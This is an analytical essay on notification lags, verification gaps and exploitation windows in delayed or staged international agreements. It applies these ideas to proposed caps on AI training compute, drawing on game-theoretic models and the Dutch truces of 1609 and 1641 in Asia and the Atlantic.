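# Notification lags and exploitation windows in staged or delayed international AI agreements

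## How agreements take effect, and what can happen before they do

International agreements often take effect some time after the parties settle their terms. A ceasefire may begin at a set hour a day or two later, and parliaments may take years to approve an arms treaty. Until the agreement takes effect, a party can still do what it has promised to stop, and the approaching limit may give it a reason to do more of it, and faster. This problem has long affected truces, arms limits and conservation bans. It would also affect any agreement between governments to restrict the training of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because that agreement would need time to take effect too.

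In an invented example, two neighbouring states, Arden and Brey, keep artillery in a valley they both claim. On day 0, their negotiators agree that neither side will bring in more guns, but that guns already in the valley when the ban begins may stay. Artillery units learn of the agreement on day 10. The ban takes effect on day 30. Inspectors from a neutral country start counting guns on day 150.

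The negotiators sign the text on day 0, but signature alone does not always bind a state. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, when a treaty requires later approval, a signature shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, though it does create a limited duty of good faith in the meantime. The state consents to be bound through ratification, an international act that usually follows approval by its own parliament. If Arden and Brey exchange their ratifications on day 20, the treaty then enters into force, meaning that it becomes legally binding on both. The ban on new guns still starts only on day 30, its effective date, when the parties must begin to comply with that particular obligation. Entry into force and effective date often coincide, but a treaty can be in force for years before one of its limits applies.

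Four stretches of time in the example also have names.

| Term | Meaning | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | The whole time between the moment the parties agree or announce terms and the moment the terms bind and someone can check them | Days 0 to 150 |
| Notification lag | The time between the conclusion of the agreement and the moment those who must carry it out learn of it | Days 0 to 10 |
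| Verification gap | The time between the effective date of a limit and the start of checks able to detect a breach | Days 30 to 150 |
| Exploitation window | The part of the interval in which a party can gain a lasting advantage by doing what it has agreed to stop | Days 0 to 30, and perhaps as late as day 150 |

The exploitation window is the hardest of these to measure, because it depends on what counts as a lasting advantage. Arden can bring forty guns into the valley on day 25 without breaking the ban, and the terms allow those guns to stay. Had the two states agreed to stop patrol flights instead, a few extra flights on day 25 would leave Arden with very little advantage on day 31. The window also depends on how long the act takes. If guns need three weeks on the road, they have to leave the depot by day 9, so a government that hesitates until day 15 is too late.

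Arden's gain also depends on how the agreement treats guns already in place. Grandfathering means allowing all or some of what existed before a rule began to remain, and the valley agreement grandfathers every gun present on day 30. Day 30 is therefore the baseline date, when stocks or activity levels are measured to set the reference for the limit. If the baseline date were day 0, Arden would have to remove its forty guns. The two governments could also have added a standstill, a promise not to increase the activity or stock being limited while the main terms are pending.

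The notification lag in this example does little harm because the batteries learn of the ban twenty days before it binds them. If the ban had bound them from day 5, the gunners would have spent five days violating it without knowing it existed. To observers across the valley, this would have looked the same as deliberate cheating. It would be morally different if a government knew the terms and withheld them from its own commanders, even though the resulting violation would be the same.

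### What starts an obligation

The valley ban begins on a fixed date. It could instead have begun for each battery when the order arrived, or for both states once some condition was met. The type of trigger (date, notice or condition) determines how long the delay lasts and who can foresee its end.

Under a rule of receipt, an agreement binds each unit when notice reaches it, so an artillery battery beside the road stops firing on day 10 and one on a snowbound pass stops on day 25. Treaty law still uses this trigger for some formal acts. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state that has exempted itself from part of a treaty can withdraw the exemption, but the withdrawal takes effect for another state only when that state has received notice of it.

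When an agreement takes effect on a fixed date, all parties start together and know in advance how long the old rules will last. The United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties gives the example of the 1994 supplementary agreement on Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which named 16 November 1994 in its text. If the agreement had not entered into force by then, states that had accepted the arrangement would start carrying it out anyway. Lawyers call this provisional application, in which parties agree to carry out a treaty's terms before it enters into force. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines makes it optional. A state that ratified early could declare that it would observe the core ban at once, before the convention entered into force on 1 March 1999.

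Treaties among many states often set conditions for entry into force. A treaty may require a certain number of ratifications, or ratification by a certain category of states, and it may add a waiting period after that. Nobody can then tell on day 0 how long the interval will be. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years later. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999. A condition also lets the slowest party control part of the timetable. If Brey gains from delay, and the ban cannot take effect until Brey ratifies it, Brey can lengthen the interval by letting its parliament move slowly.

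### Why the parties accept a delay

Slow communication used to be the main reason for the delay between concluding an agreement and putting it into effect. When orders went by horse and sail, a distant squadron could not observe a peace between two courts until it heard about it. Radio and telephone have mostly removed this delay between capitals. Some delay remains further down the chain of command, where an order still has to pass through several headquarters before it reaches the people who are firing.

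Domestic approval takes longer, and the delay is deliberate. The United Nations handbook explains that signature subject to ratification gives a state time to seek approval at home and pass any necessary laws before it takes on international obligations. Two governments can bind themselves faster by signature alone or by exchanging notes, and they sometimes choose the latter to avoid the legislature. States tend to use these faster methods for routine matters, whereas parliaments expect to be asked about limits on weapons or on a large industry.

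A state that has ratified an agreement may still be unable to comply immediately. It may have to scrap ships or dismantle missiles, and the other side will want to observe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected several such precedents for a draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. START I entered into force in 1994 and required each side to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Inspection also takes preparation. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons left the details of inspection to separate arrangements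 between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. When inspection is negotiated separately, a prohibition can be in force before inspectors have settled their terms of access.

Such work is a reason to proceed in steps. In a staged agreement, obligations begin one after another, on set dates or when conditions are met. Arden and Brey might ban new guns from day 30, withdraw half of the old ones by day 300, and withdraw the rest only after the inspectors had confirmed the first withdrawal. Each stage then has its own effective date and possibly its own exploitation window.

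Because these are all legitimate reasons for delay, it is hard to tell from the request alone why a government wants more time. A government that asks for ninety days instead of thirty may need them to pass a law, but it may also want them to move guns.

### Cases that resemble use of the window

Suppose that Arden's forty guns arrive on day 40 instead of day 25. The convoy is now a breach because the ban is in force, whereas on day 25 it was legal or close to it. In both cases, no inspector is there to count the guns until day 150, so a party can still gain a lasting advantage during the verification gap. But earlier inspection would deter only the day 40 convoy. The day 25 convoy breaks no limit that an inspector could enforce, so only different terms (an earlier effective date or baseline date, or a standstill) would address it.

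By day 400 the inspectors have been at work for months. If Brey now hides guns in a tunnel, hoping to seize the valley before Arden can react, it is attempting a breakout, which means breaking a limit to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. Arden's safety then depends on its response window, the time a compliant party has to detect and answer a breakout before it loses its position. The danger peculiar to the interval ends once the terms bind and the checks work, but the danger of breakout may only begin to build then. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies secret breakout from an imagined pause in AI development between the United States and China. In that setting, computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret programme needs to reach the frozen frontier.

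Pressure before day 0 is a separate case. If Arden shells the valley during the talks to get better terms, it isn't exploiting an agreed limit, because none exists yet. The distinction is less clear when everyone expects a ban but nobody has concluded one. Counting the interval from the announcement of terms, as well as from their conclusion, covers the case of a regulator that publishes its plans a year ahead, but still excludes a rush that starts on a rumour, even if the motive is the same.

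Activity in the interval also does not prove exploitation by itself. Arden may have scheduled the day 25 convoy the previous spring. To show that the coming ban caused it, one would want evidence that Arden moved more guns than planned, or moved them sooner, and ideally that somebody gave the ban as the reason.

### Training compute, chips and model weights

In an agreement on AI, the limited activity would mostly be training. A developer trains a model by running a vast amount of arithmetic on specialised processors, which gradually sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Large models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Compute means processing power, and training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as one addition or multiplication.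 *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, describes AI chips as processors built to do very many of these operations in parallel. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, so the amount of training a party can do in an interval depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long it runs them.

Because chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. This is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed, which real training does not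 reach, would need two years to perform that much computation, and a data centre with 100,000 of them would need about three hours. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five hundred times the proposed limit. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

A compute limit such as 10^24 operations means little until the parties agree how to count. Epoch AI leaves fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, out of its main figure and records it separately. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues counts fine-tuning as a separate training run and sets a stricter limit on it for models that already exist. A developer that already has a model's weights can copy them and keep using the model after a ban on training begins. If the developer has published the weights,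 Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop others from using them.

A compute cap is an upper limit on the training compute of a model. A pause, in the strict sense, stops the advance of AI capabilities altogether. Usage varies, and the "Compute Pause Button" described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is a cap, since it would block training runs above a threshold. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that even a cap below the amounts of compute in common use would not pause development, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models under it. Proposals that aim for a full halt therefore add other measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) combines a cap with monitoring of chips and restrictions on research that would weaken the cap. In the hypothetical pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each side declares its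 compute, inspectors count the chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. A cap could in principle take effect the day governments announce it, but audits can start only after the clusters have been found.

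## When it pays to use the interval

A party gains by exploiting the interval only if what it keeps afterwards outweighs the effort and the risk to the agreement. Suppose that Arden is deciding whether to send extra guns into the valley before the ban begins. Let L be the length of the interval in days and, to keep the sums simple, assume that Arden can use all of it. Each day of convoys gives Arden an advantage g and costs it c in extra effort. Arden may later have to give up a share r of the advantage, for instance by sending some guns home. The convoys also raise by q the chance that the agreement collapses, and a collapse would cost Arden V. Using the interval pays when

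gL(1 − r) > cL + qV

The left side is the advantage Arden keeps. The right side adds the cost of the effort to the expected loss from a collapse.

With the invented values g = 1, c = 0.2, q = 0.3, V = 200 and r = 0, Arden gains 120 over an interval of 120 days. It spends 24 on the convoys and bears an expected loss of 60, so it comes out 36 ahead. Over 30 days it gains 30, spends 6 and bears the same expected loss, so it comes out 36 behind. The break-even length is qV / (g(1 − r) − c), or 75 days. A longer interval is more tempting because the gain grows every day, while the formula treats the expected loss from risking the agreement as a fixed 60, however long the convoys run.

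If Arden expects to give up half of its advantage later, it keeps a gain of 60 after 120 days, while the effort is still 84, so the convoys are no longer worthwhile. The interval would have to be longer than 200 days to make them so. If Arden expects to give up four-fifths, each day's remaining gain only just covers that day's effort, and no interval is long enough to make the convoys worthwhile.

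The result depends heavily on whether Arden takes on the risk all at once. Brey may react to the mere fact of a build-up, in which case the first convoy creates most of the risk, or it may become a little more likely to walk out with every convoy it sees. If each day adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of collapse, q still reaches 0.3 after 120 days. Each day brings Arden a net gain of 0.8 and an expected loss of 0.5, so the convoys are worthwhile in a short interval as well as in a long one. At half a percentage point a day, the expected loss is 1 a day, and the convoys are not worthwhile in any interval of up to 200 days, when q reaches 1. When the risk builds up gradually, a shorter interval reduces the number of guns that arrive but does not change whether sending them is worthwhile.

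### When both sides build up

The advantage g is relative to Brey, so it disappears if Brey also builds up. The table below gives each side's result in the same invented units. It assumes that each side loses 200 in a collapse and that the added chance of collapse is 0.3 whether one side builds up or both do.

| | 120-day interval | 30-day interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds up | Arden 0, Brey 0 | Arden 0, Brey 0 |
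| Only Arden builds up | Arden +36, Brey −180 | Arden −36, Brey −90 |
| Both build up | Arden −84, Brey −84 | Arden −66, Brey −66 |

If both sides build up for 120 days, their new guns cancel out, but each side still pays for its convoys and bears the risk of collapse. Both would be better off if neither had started. But whatever Brey does, Arden does better by building up. It gets 36 instead of 0 if Brey holds back, and −84 instead of −180 if Brey builds up. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes the same ordering of outcomes in its model of an AI pause.

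With the 30-day interval, Arden now loses by building up alone, so it will hold back if it trusts Brey to do the same. But if it expects Brey to build up, it does better to build up too, because −66 is less bad than −90. Shortening the interval removes greed as a motive for building up, but not fear. Political scientists call this remaining problem the security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself provokes a response that leaves both worse off.

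The fearful motive weakens if a second build-up raises the risk of collapse further. If each side's convoys independently carry a 0.3 risk of collapse, the combined risk is 0.51, and the second side to build up adds 0.21. That is an expected loss of 42, so answering Brey's build-up is worthwhile only if the interval is longer than 52.5 days. In a 30-day interval, Arden would hold back even if it expected Brey to build up.

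### When the future restrains the parties

Arden and Brey will still be neighbours after day 30, and what they expect from later dealings can deter them from using the interval. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce it. In the second phase, each state can gain by reneging until the other detects this and responds, after which neither cooperates again. If detection and response were instant, reneging would gain nothing. On Fearon's account, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere came close to this, because each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing and then do the same.

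His condition for compliance shows how much delay an agreement can tolerate. Let Δ be the delay in years before the other state responds, and i the discount rate, meaning the rate at which a government marks down future benefits. Let z be the yearly benefit of keeping to the deal, a the yearly gain from cheating while the other side complies, and k the yearly cost when nobody cooperates. The state complies if

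iΔ ≤ ln[(a + k)/(a − z)]

With invented values of a = 2, k = 1 and z = 0.5, the right side is about 0.69. A government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would then comply even if detection took almost seven years, but one that discounts it by 100 per cent a year, perhaps because it expects to lose office soon, would comply only if detection took about eight months or less.

The verification gap is a delay of this kind, but the period before the effective date is not. A convoy on day 25 breaches nothing, so Brey has to decide whether to treat it as bad faith. V reflects how much the future matters here. A government loses more in a collapse when the agreement is likely to last longer and when the government cares more about later years. In the 120-day example, Arden holds back once V exceeds 320, or once q exceeds 0.48 with V still at 200.

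Several things weaken this restraint, including a shift in power. Fearon points out that tit-for-tat, in which each side answers cheating with cheating, can fail when a gain now changes later bargaining positions. If Arden's new guns command the valley, Brey can still threaten to leave the agreement, but open rivalry would now favour Arden. The build-up has made Brey's threat less believable and a collapse less harmful to Arden, so q and V both fall.

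Timing also affects whether it pays to use the interval. In theory, cooperation can unravel when both sides know which round is the last, since nobody can punish cheating in that round. Fearon gives this effect little weight because it is fragile and can vanish if, for example, the parties do not share knowledge of the final date. With a fixed effective date, they do share it. If guns arrive on the last evening, Brey has no time to match them, because from the next morning a matching convoy would be a breach. Brey can still respond by abandoning the agreement, but that is a much larger step, and a government that doubts it would go that far has reason to send its own guns early.

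A long future also makes it harder to reach agreement, which is Fearon's main point. If a deal will last for decades, it is worth holding out for better terms. In the slowest equilibrium of one of his examples, two states that discount the future by 10 per cent a year agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait, from one year to two. Most of this bargaining happens before day 0, outside the interval. But governments that leave the inspection terms for later talks move some of it into the interval, which makes the interval longer.

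Some scholars doubt that deliberate cheating is much of a problem. Fearon quotes Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argue that ministers would not put so much work into treaties unless they expected treaties to constrain the parties. Fearon replies that governments do not bargain seriously where they expect enforcement to fail, so the worst cases never produce an agreement to study. A good compliance record would also not include any build-up before the effective date.

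### Effect on notice or on a common date

So far, both sides have learned of the terms at the same time. Now suppose that Arden and Brey are at war and agree to a truce. Arden's forces hear of it on day 10, but Brey's forces are beyond the mountains and don't hear until day 60.

If the truce binds each army when notice arrives, Arden's forces stop on day 10 and Brey's go on attacking until day 60, leaving Arden's army exposed for 50 days. The two governments could instead choose a common date, but it can't be earlier than day 60 if every unit is to know of the truce before it binds. Neither army would then have to stop while the other continues, but both could fight for 60 days, raising the total fighting time allowed from 70 army-days to 120.

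The common date also gives units that learn of the truce early a motive to attack before it takes effect. Under a rule of receipt, a unit stops as soon as it learns of the truce, so it has no time to exploit the knowledge. Under the common date, both armies may legally fight until day 60. Arden's units know for 50 days that they may keep whatever ground they hold on that day, and they can plan attacks accordingly. Brey's units can't, because they don't learn this until the last day.

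On the other hand, a rule of receipt gives a government a reason to send its messenger slowly. Each day Brey delays the order is another day of one-sided fighting, for little extra effort, and Brey can blame the delay on the roads. A common date removes this incentive, since a late order would only leave Brey's own troops in breach. With a compromise date, such as day 30, Arden's units would have only 20 days to exploit their knowledge, but Brey's units would spend 30 days violating a truce they had not heard of. Which rule is better depends on whether uneven exposure or a deliberate final push would do more damage.

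### Why uncertain messages cannot produce a simultaneous stop

The commanders cannot avoid the long wait by exchanging messages until each is sure the other is ready to stop. The coordinated-attack problem, a puzzle from computer science, shows why. Two generals on opposite hills will defeat the enemy in the valley if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too. The first general sends a plan to attack at dawn, but cannot rely on it until he hears that it arrived. The second general sends an acknowledgement, but then needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

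Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that two generals who will attack only together cannot coordinate an attack through messages that might be lost, no matter how many they send and even if every message arrives. Suppose that five delivered messages were enough. The general who sent the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack only together, the other must attack even if the fifth message never comes. The fifth message was therefore unnecessary, and four are enough. The same reasoning removes the fourth message and then the rest, until the generals are attacking on a plan that one of them has never received. The proof also applies to two commanders who will stop firing only if each is certain that the other will stop at the same moment.

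The generals would need common knowledge of the plan, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that each participant would have to learn infinitely many new facts, while each delivered message adds only one more level of this knowledge. Halpern and Moses show that simultaneous action always requires common knowledge, and that messages can't create it if delivery can fail. Even if the generals don't have to attack simultaneously, no procedure can guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow.

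Not knowing how long a message takes to arrive can keep two sides from ever having common knowledge of it. Slow delivery alone would be harmless. If every message took exactly one day, both sides would have common knowledge of it a day after it was sent. Halpern and Moses give the example of a message that always arrives, either at once or after a fixed delay. The sender has to wait out the delay before he can be sure that it arrived, the recipient does not know when that wait began, and each further level of knowledge requires waiting out another delay. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two sides never reach it.

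A shared clock solves this, provided that delivery is certain within a known time. Suppose the order names noon on day 60, and everyone knows that every order arrives by then. At noon, each commander knows that the other has the order and that the other knows the same of him, so both can stop without sending acknowledgements. But if the courier might never arrive, even a commander with a perfect clock may not know that the truce begins at noon. A simultaneous stop therefore requires a date late enough for the slowest courier to arrive, and the parties can exploit the terms while they wait.

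Real truces can work even if the sides do not stop at exactly the same moment. Halpern and Moses conclude that strict common knowledge is unattainable in practice because clocks always differ slightly, but if two clocks agree to within five minutes, the sides can stop within five minutes of each other. They also note that although the generals cannot be certain of acting together, they could do so with high probability under suitable assumptions about the messenger.

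The puzzle also leaves out the hostility between the parties to a truce. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes the two generals as one team with identical interests, whose only opponent is the environment that controls their messages, but Arden and Brey are each other's opponents. A commander who wants to keep fighting can pretend that no order came, and a shared clock does not make him want to stop.

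### Where the assumptions may fail

The inequality holds g constant, but gains rarely arrive at an even rate. Arden will move its nearest guns first, and once the depot is empty, a longer interval adds nothing. Other projects bring no gain until they are finished. If Arden needs a bridge that takes 90 days to build before its heavy guns can cross, an 80-day interval is useless to it, even though the break-even length is 75 days.

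The two sides may also have different things to gain from the interval. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It distinguishes the leading state, which may pause from a position of strength, from the trailing one, which is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. In the valley, the side with fewer guns might value each new gun more than the other side does. The same interval could then tempt one side and leave the other indifferent, so that a rule that applies equally to both restrains only one of them.

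A government also cannot measure these quantities well. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even length is 25 days if q is 0.1 and 125 days if q is 0.5. Doubling g to 2 lowers it to 33 days, and halving g raises it to 200. A cabinet facing a 120-day interval could therefore reach either answer with estimates that nobody could refute at the time. The chance of collapse is especially hard to judge because it depends on whether Brey sees the convoys as ordinary caution or as a sign that Arden can do without the agreement. Fearon calls it implausibly strong to assume that states know exactly how the other side values cooperation, and he builds a second version of his model without that assumption.

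Finally, "Arden" is a government, an army and several suppliers, and they do not share the costs equally. Fearon discusses the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's argument that in the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the arms race as costly, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because of their institutional interests, did not and could block concessions. Fearon replies that the chiefs had no formal veto, though their testimony to Congress could sometimes amount to one. Such divisions can prevent a sprint, if the treasury refuses to pay for the convoys, or cause one that the government as a whole would reject. A regional commander who gains from every new gun and bears none of the loss from a collapse need only compare g(1 − r) with c. With the numbers used here and r at zero, he would start sending guns on the first day of any interval, however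 short.

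## Truces that distant forces learned of late

When European courts made peace in the age of sail, their fleets and garrisons were months away, much like Brey's army beyond the mountains. Negotiators often combined the rule of receipt with a common date, and how they combined them determined how much each side could still take before the fighting had to stop.

Some earlier negotiators had excluded distant waters. Davenport (1917), in *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States*, describes an oral agreement of 1559 between France and Spain, apparently that treaties would have no force beyond certain lines in the ocean. Others had backdated an obligation. When England and Spain made peace in August 1604, they cancelled all claims for wartime losses except those for seizures made after 24 April 1603, so a captain who had hurried to profit from the last sixteen months of the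 war could still face claims. The truces of 1609 and 1641 were instead set to start on future dates, as were the rules on captures at sea in the peace of 1814.

A commander who attacks after his government has signed a peace may not have heard of it. He may have heard and be using the time left before it binds him, or he may know that it already binds him and pretend otherwise. Orders, sailing dates and the speed of the mail help distinguish these cases.

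### The Twelve Years' Truce in Asia, 1609

The Dutch provinces had been at war with Spain, on and off, since 1567, according to Lesaffer's *Introduction* to a volume on the 1609 truce (2014). Portugal then had the same king as Spain, so the Dutch East India Company (VOC) treated Portuguese ships and forts in Asia as enemy targets. The two sides signed the twelve-year truce at Antwerp on 9 April. The States General, the Dutch governing assembly, ratified it within days, and the king of Spain did so on 7 July.

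In Europe the truce began at once. Outside Europe, Article 5 delayed it by a year, until 9 April 1610, because word needed a long time to reach the ships and troops there. If word came sooner, fighting had to stop from that moment. After that date, a hostile act was a breach even if the person who committed it had not heard of the truce, and his side had to make good the damage without delay.

Article 5's one-year delay reflected an estimate of sailing times, but the clause also had a diplomatic purpose. Trade with the Indies had been the hardest subject of the talks, and the Spanish side refused to write the word "Indies" into the treaty in case other governments demanded the same concession. The negotiators instead disguised the permission to trade in phrases about places "outside the limits". According to Davenport, the French mediator, Pierre Jeannin, insisted on Article 5 to make the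 meaning unmistakable, since a rule about how long news would take to travel beyond the limits made sense only if the truce applied there. The Spanish side agreed very reluctantly.

It also gave the VOC time to improve its position. The French and English mediators certified that neither side's subjects could trade without permission at places in the Indies that the other held. The company could therefore keep Spanish and Portuguese merchants out of every harbour it controlled when the truce took hold, for the rest of the twelve years. Article 3 let each side keep what it held "at present", without specifying whether that meant April 1609 or, in Asia, the later day when the truce began there. Many of the merchants involved had opposed any settlement. They expected peaceful trade to earn less than trade in armed ships, so, like Arden's regional commander, they had little to lose from a collapse.

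The company's directors had acted on this interest before there was a truce. During the talks in 1608, they instructed Admiral Pieter Verhoeff, who was already on his way to Asia with a fleet, to win the clove and nutmeg islands, by treaty or by force. They had good reason to hurry him, because by that spring the negotiators at The Hague had drafted an article for a truce in the Indies and sent it to Spain for approval. Verhoeff went to the Banda Islands, the source of nutmeg, and the Dutch established a fort on the island of Nera in 1609. *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (Van Ittersum, 2016) calls his voyage crucial in shifting the balance of power there, because the Bandanese had never had to accept a European garrison before.

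The dates make the fort an imperfect example of exploiting the delay. Islanders killed Verhoeff on Nera in May 1609, about six weeks after the signing and long before the news could have reached him, so he and his men did not know of the truce. His orders anticipated one, but they were written before the terms were agreed, and so before the delay began. The company also had another motive. Van Ittersum notes that the historian Jurriën van Goor emphasises the directors' long-term plan to monopolise the spice trade, and they might well have wanted a fort on Nera even if Spain had refused to negotiate. The orders are evidence that the directors wanted results soon, but weaker evidence that there would have been no fort without the prospect of a truce.

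The company took Nera from the Bandanese, not from Spain or Portugal. The Portuguese had traded in the Banda Islands but never managed to station troops there. The Bandanese were not party to the truce and had no claim under it.

The news itself hurt another Asian party, the kingdom of Johor, on the straits near Singapore. Johor had been one of the VOC's main allies against the Portuguese in Melaka since 1603. Borschberg (2009), in *The Johor-VOC Alliance and the Twelve Years’ Truce*, finds that word of the truce reached its court in December 1609, about eight months after the signing and four months before the final date. If this counted as notice under Article 5, the Dutch there had to stop fighting at once. The ruler of Johor and his younger brother, Raja Bongsu, were furious, and evidently felt that the Dutch had left them to fight Melaka alone.

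At Antwerp, the Dutch deputies declared that they would help any friendly ruler in the Indies who came under attack, and that doing so would not break the truce. In June 1609, France and England also promised to support the Dutch if Spain harassed Asian princes for trading with the Dutch. But these promises concerned defence, whereas Johor had been fighting a war alongside the company and depended on it for money and ammunition. Borschberg argues that confusion over the news deepened the divisions at court. In October 1610, the faction friendly to the Portuguese arranged a peace with them, and Raja Bongsu and his pro-Dutch party fell from power, so Portugal gained from the truce in Johor without capturing anything.

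The truce held in Europe until it expired in 1621, but it held much less well in Asia. In late April 1610, about two weeks after the final date, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Juan de Silva, attacked a Dutch squadron near Manila and killed its commander, François Wittert. The date alone is not enough to tell whether either man knew of the truce, so Silva may have attacked in ignorance or in bad faith. Article 5 required the damage to be repaired in either case, but the difference matters for judging the attack. Dutch and Spanish forces fought again in Asian waters later in the truce, when neither could plausibly have still been waiting for news of it.

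### The Dutch-Portuguese truce of 1641

Portugal broke away from Spain in December 1640, and its new king, John IV, needed allies against his former sovereign. The Dutch were willing to help, but their two trading companies had spent twenty years seizing Portuguese colonies and did not want to stop. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) took Malacca in January 1641, five months before any treaty, so that conquest was an ordinary act of war. The Dutch West India Company held a large part of Brazil and several former Portuguese posts in West Africa.

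The Portuguese ambassador reached the States General in April and proposed a ten-year truce. According to Davenport, the West India Company opposed any truce with Portugal, and the VOC insisted that any truce begin only after a delay. The province of Holland suggested limiting it to Europe until more was known about conditions in the East. The inland provinces and the Prince of Orange cared more about the war on land and wanted an alliance quickly. In the end, the States General agreed that the ambassador should accept the companies' own draft articles, with some changes. The companies thus helped decide when the truce would halt their conquests. The two sides signed at The Hague on 12 June 1641.

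The truce had a different trigger in each company's territory. The earliest and latest dates in the table follow from the arrival of Portugal's ratification in February 1642.

| Region | What started the truce | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, and other places outside the companies' territories | Signature | 12 June 1641 |
| Brazil and West Africa (West India Company) | Arrival of Portugal's ratification at The Hague, followed by public notice in the place concerned | February 1642 at the earliest |
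| Asia (VOC) | One year after Portugal's ratification reached The Hague, or the arrival of notice | February 1643 at the latest |

Later accounts do not always make these distinctions. *Calling the shots*, a study of how the VOC made decisions about war in the 1650s, dates the start of the truce to 12 June 1641 and gives no separate date for Asia. That date is right for Europe but not for the colonies. The way the Dutch published the treaty may have contributed to the confusion. On 13 June, the States General proclaimed an immediate end to hostilities, but only outside the companies' territories. A printed extract in the Morgan Library & Museum covers the same area and omits the articles on the truce in Brazil, Africa and Asia.

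The parties had promised to ratify within three months, by 12 September. King John's ratification is dated 18 November and reached The Hague only the following February. The States General then ratified over the objections of Holland and Zeeland. The cause of Portugal's lateness is uncertain, but the king declared in his ratification that he would have to refer the promise of religious freedom for Dutch Protestants to the Pope, which may have been one difficulty.

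While the ratification was pending, West India Company forces captured three Portuguese possessions. A fleet under Cornelis Jol took Luanda, the chief town of Angola, in late August 1641 and the island of São Tomé in October. Another expedition from Dutch Brazil took Maranhão, on the northern coast, in late November. The truce had not yet begun in the company's territory, so none of these captures breached it. Under Article 12, each side's subjects would also keep what they held when notice of the truce arrived, which made the baseline date as late as possible.

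Meanwhile, Article 27 required the States General to send Portugal's king fifteen warships and five smaller vessels without waiting for his ratification. The fleet reached Lisbon in the autumn of 1641 and was protecting the Portuguese coast in the same months that other Dutch ships were taking Portuguese colonies. The negotiators could evidently make an obligation start before ratification when they wanted to.

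Most of the companies' opportunity came from the terms themselves, because the companies had made the truce depend on both ratification and notice. Davenport attributes the opportunity to the delay in ratification, but judging by the dates, punctual ratification would probably have saved little. Luanda fell before the three months were up. Even if the document had reached The Hague on 12 September, notice would have taken two or three months to cross the Atlantic, too late to save São Tomé and perhaps Maranhão.

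The evidence of intent is stronger for the West India Company's directors than for its commanders. By Davenport's account, the Dutch made these conquests in response to suggestions from the company, whose directors knew of the negotiations. But Jol sailed from Recife, the Dutch capital in Brazil, on 30 May, about two weeks before the signing, so he could not have been reacting to the signed treaty. The company also had an older reason to want Luanda, which supplied slaves for its Brazilian sugar plantations. Ignorance is a much less convincing explanation for Maranhão, which fell more than five months after the signing, when news of the treaty had probably reached Recife.

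Portuguese ambassadors repeatedly demanded the three places back, without success. By the end of 1648, however, the Dutch had lost all three, and most of what they held in Brazil, to uprisings that the Portuguese government supported to some extent. The company had kept its gains of 1641 for seven years at most. The last Dutch forts in Brazil surrendered in 1654. It is hard to say how far the captures caused the later losses, since many Portuguese settlers in Brazil had their own reasons to rebel against Dutch rule. But the captures gave Lisbon no reason to preserve the truce. Talks between the two governments collapsed in 1649, and the States General broke them off for good in March 1651, before the truce's ten years were over.

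In Asia, the VOC did everything it could to postpone the peace so that it could conquer more of southern India, according to *Calling the shots*. The war continued even after the latest starting date, in February 1643. The company claimed the cinnamon lands around its fort at Galle, in Ceylon, and resumed fighting when the Portuguese refused to hand them over. In January 1644 it captured the Portuguese fort at Negombo, also in Ceylon. Officials of the two sides agreed on a working truce at Goa only that November, almost three and a half years after the signing.

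The capture of Negombo differs from that of Luanda because by 1644 both sides had heard of the truce and should have been bound by it. The company argued that Portugal was withholding territory that the treaty had given to the Dutch, rather than pleading ignorance. That claim may have been sincere, but it also suited a company that had wanted more time from the beginning, and the quarrel over Galle makes the two motives hard to separate.

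### The Treaty of Ghent, 1814

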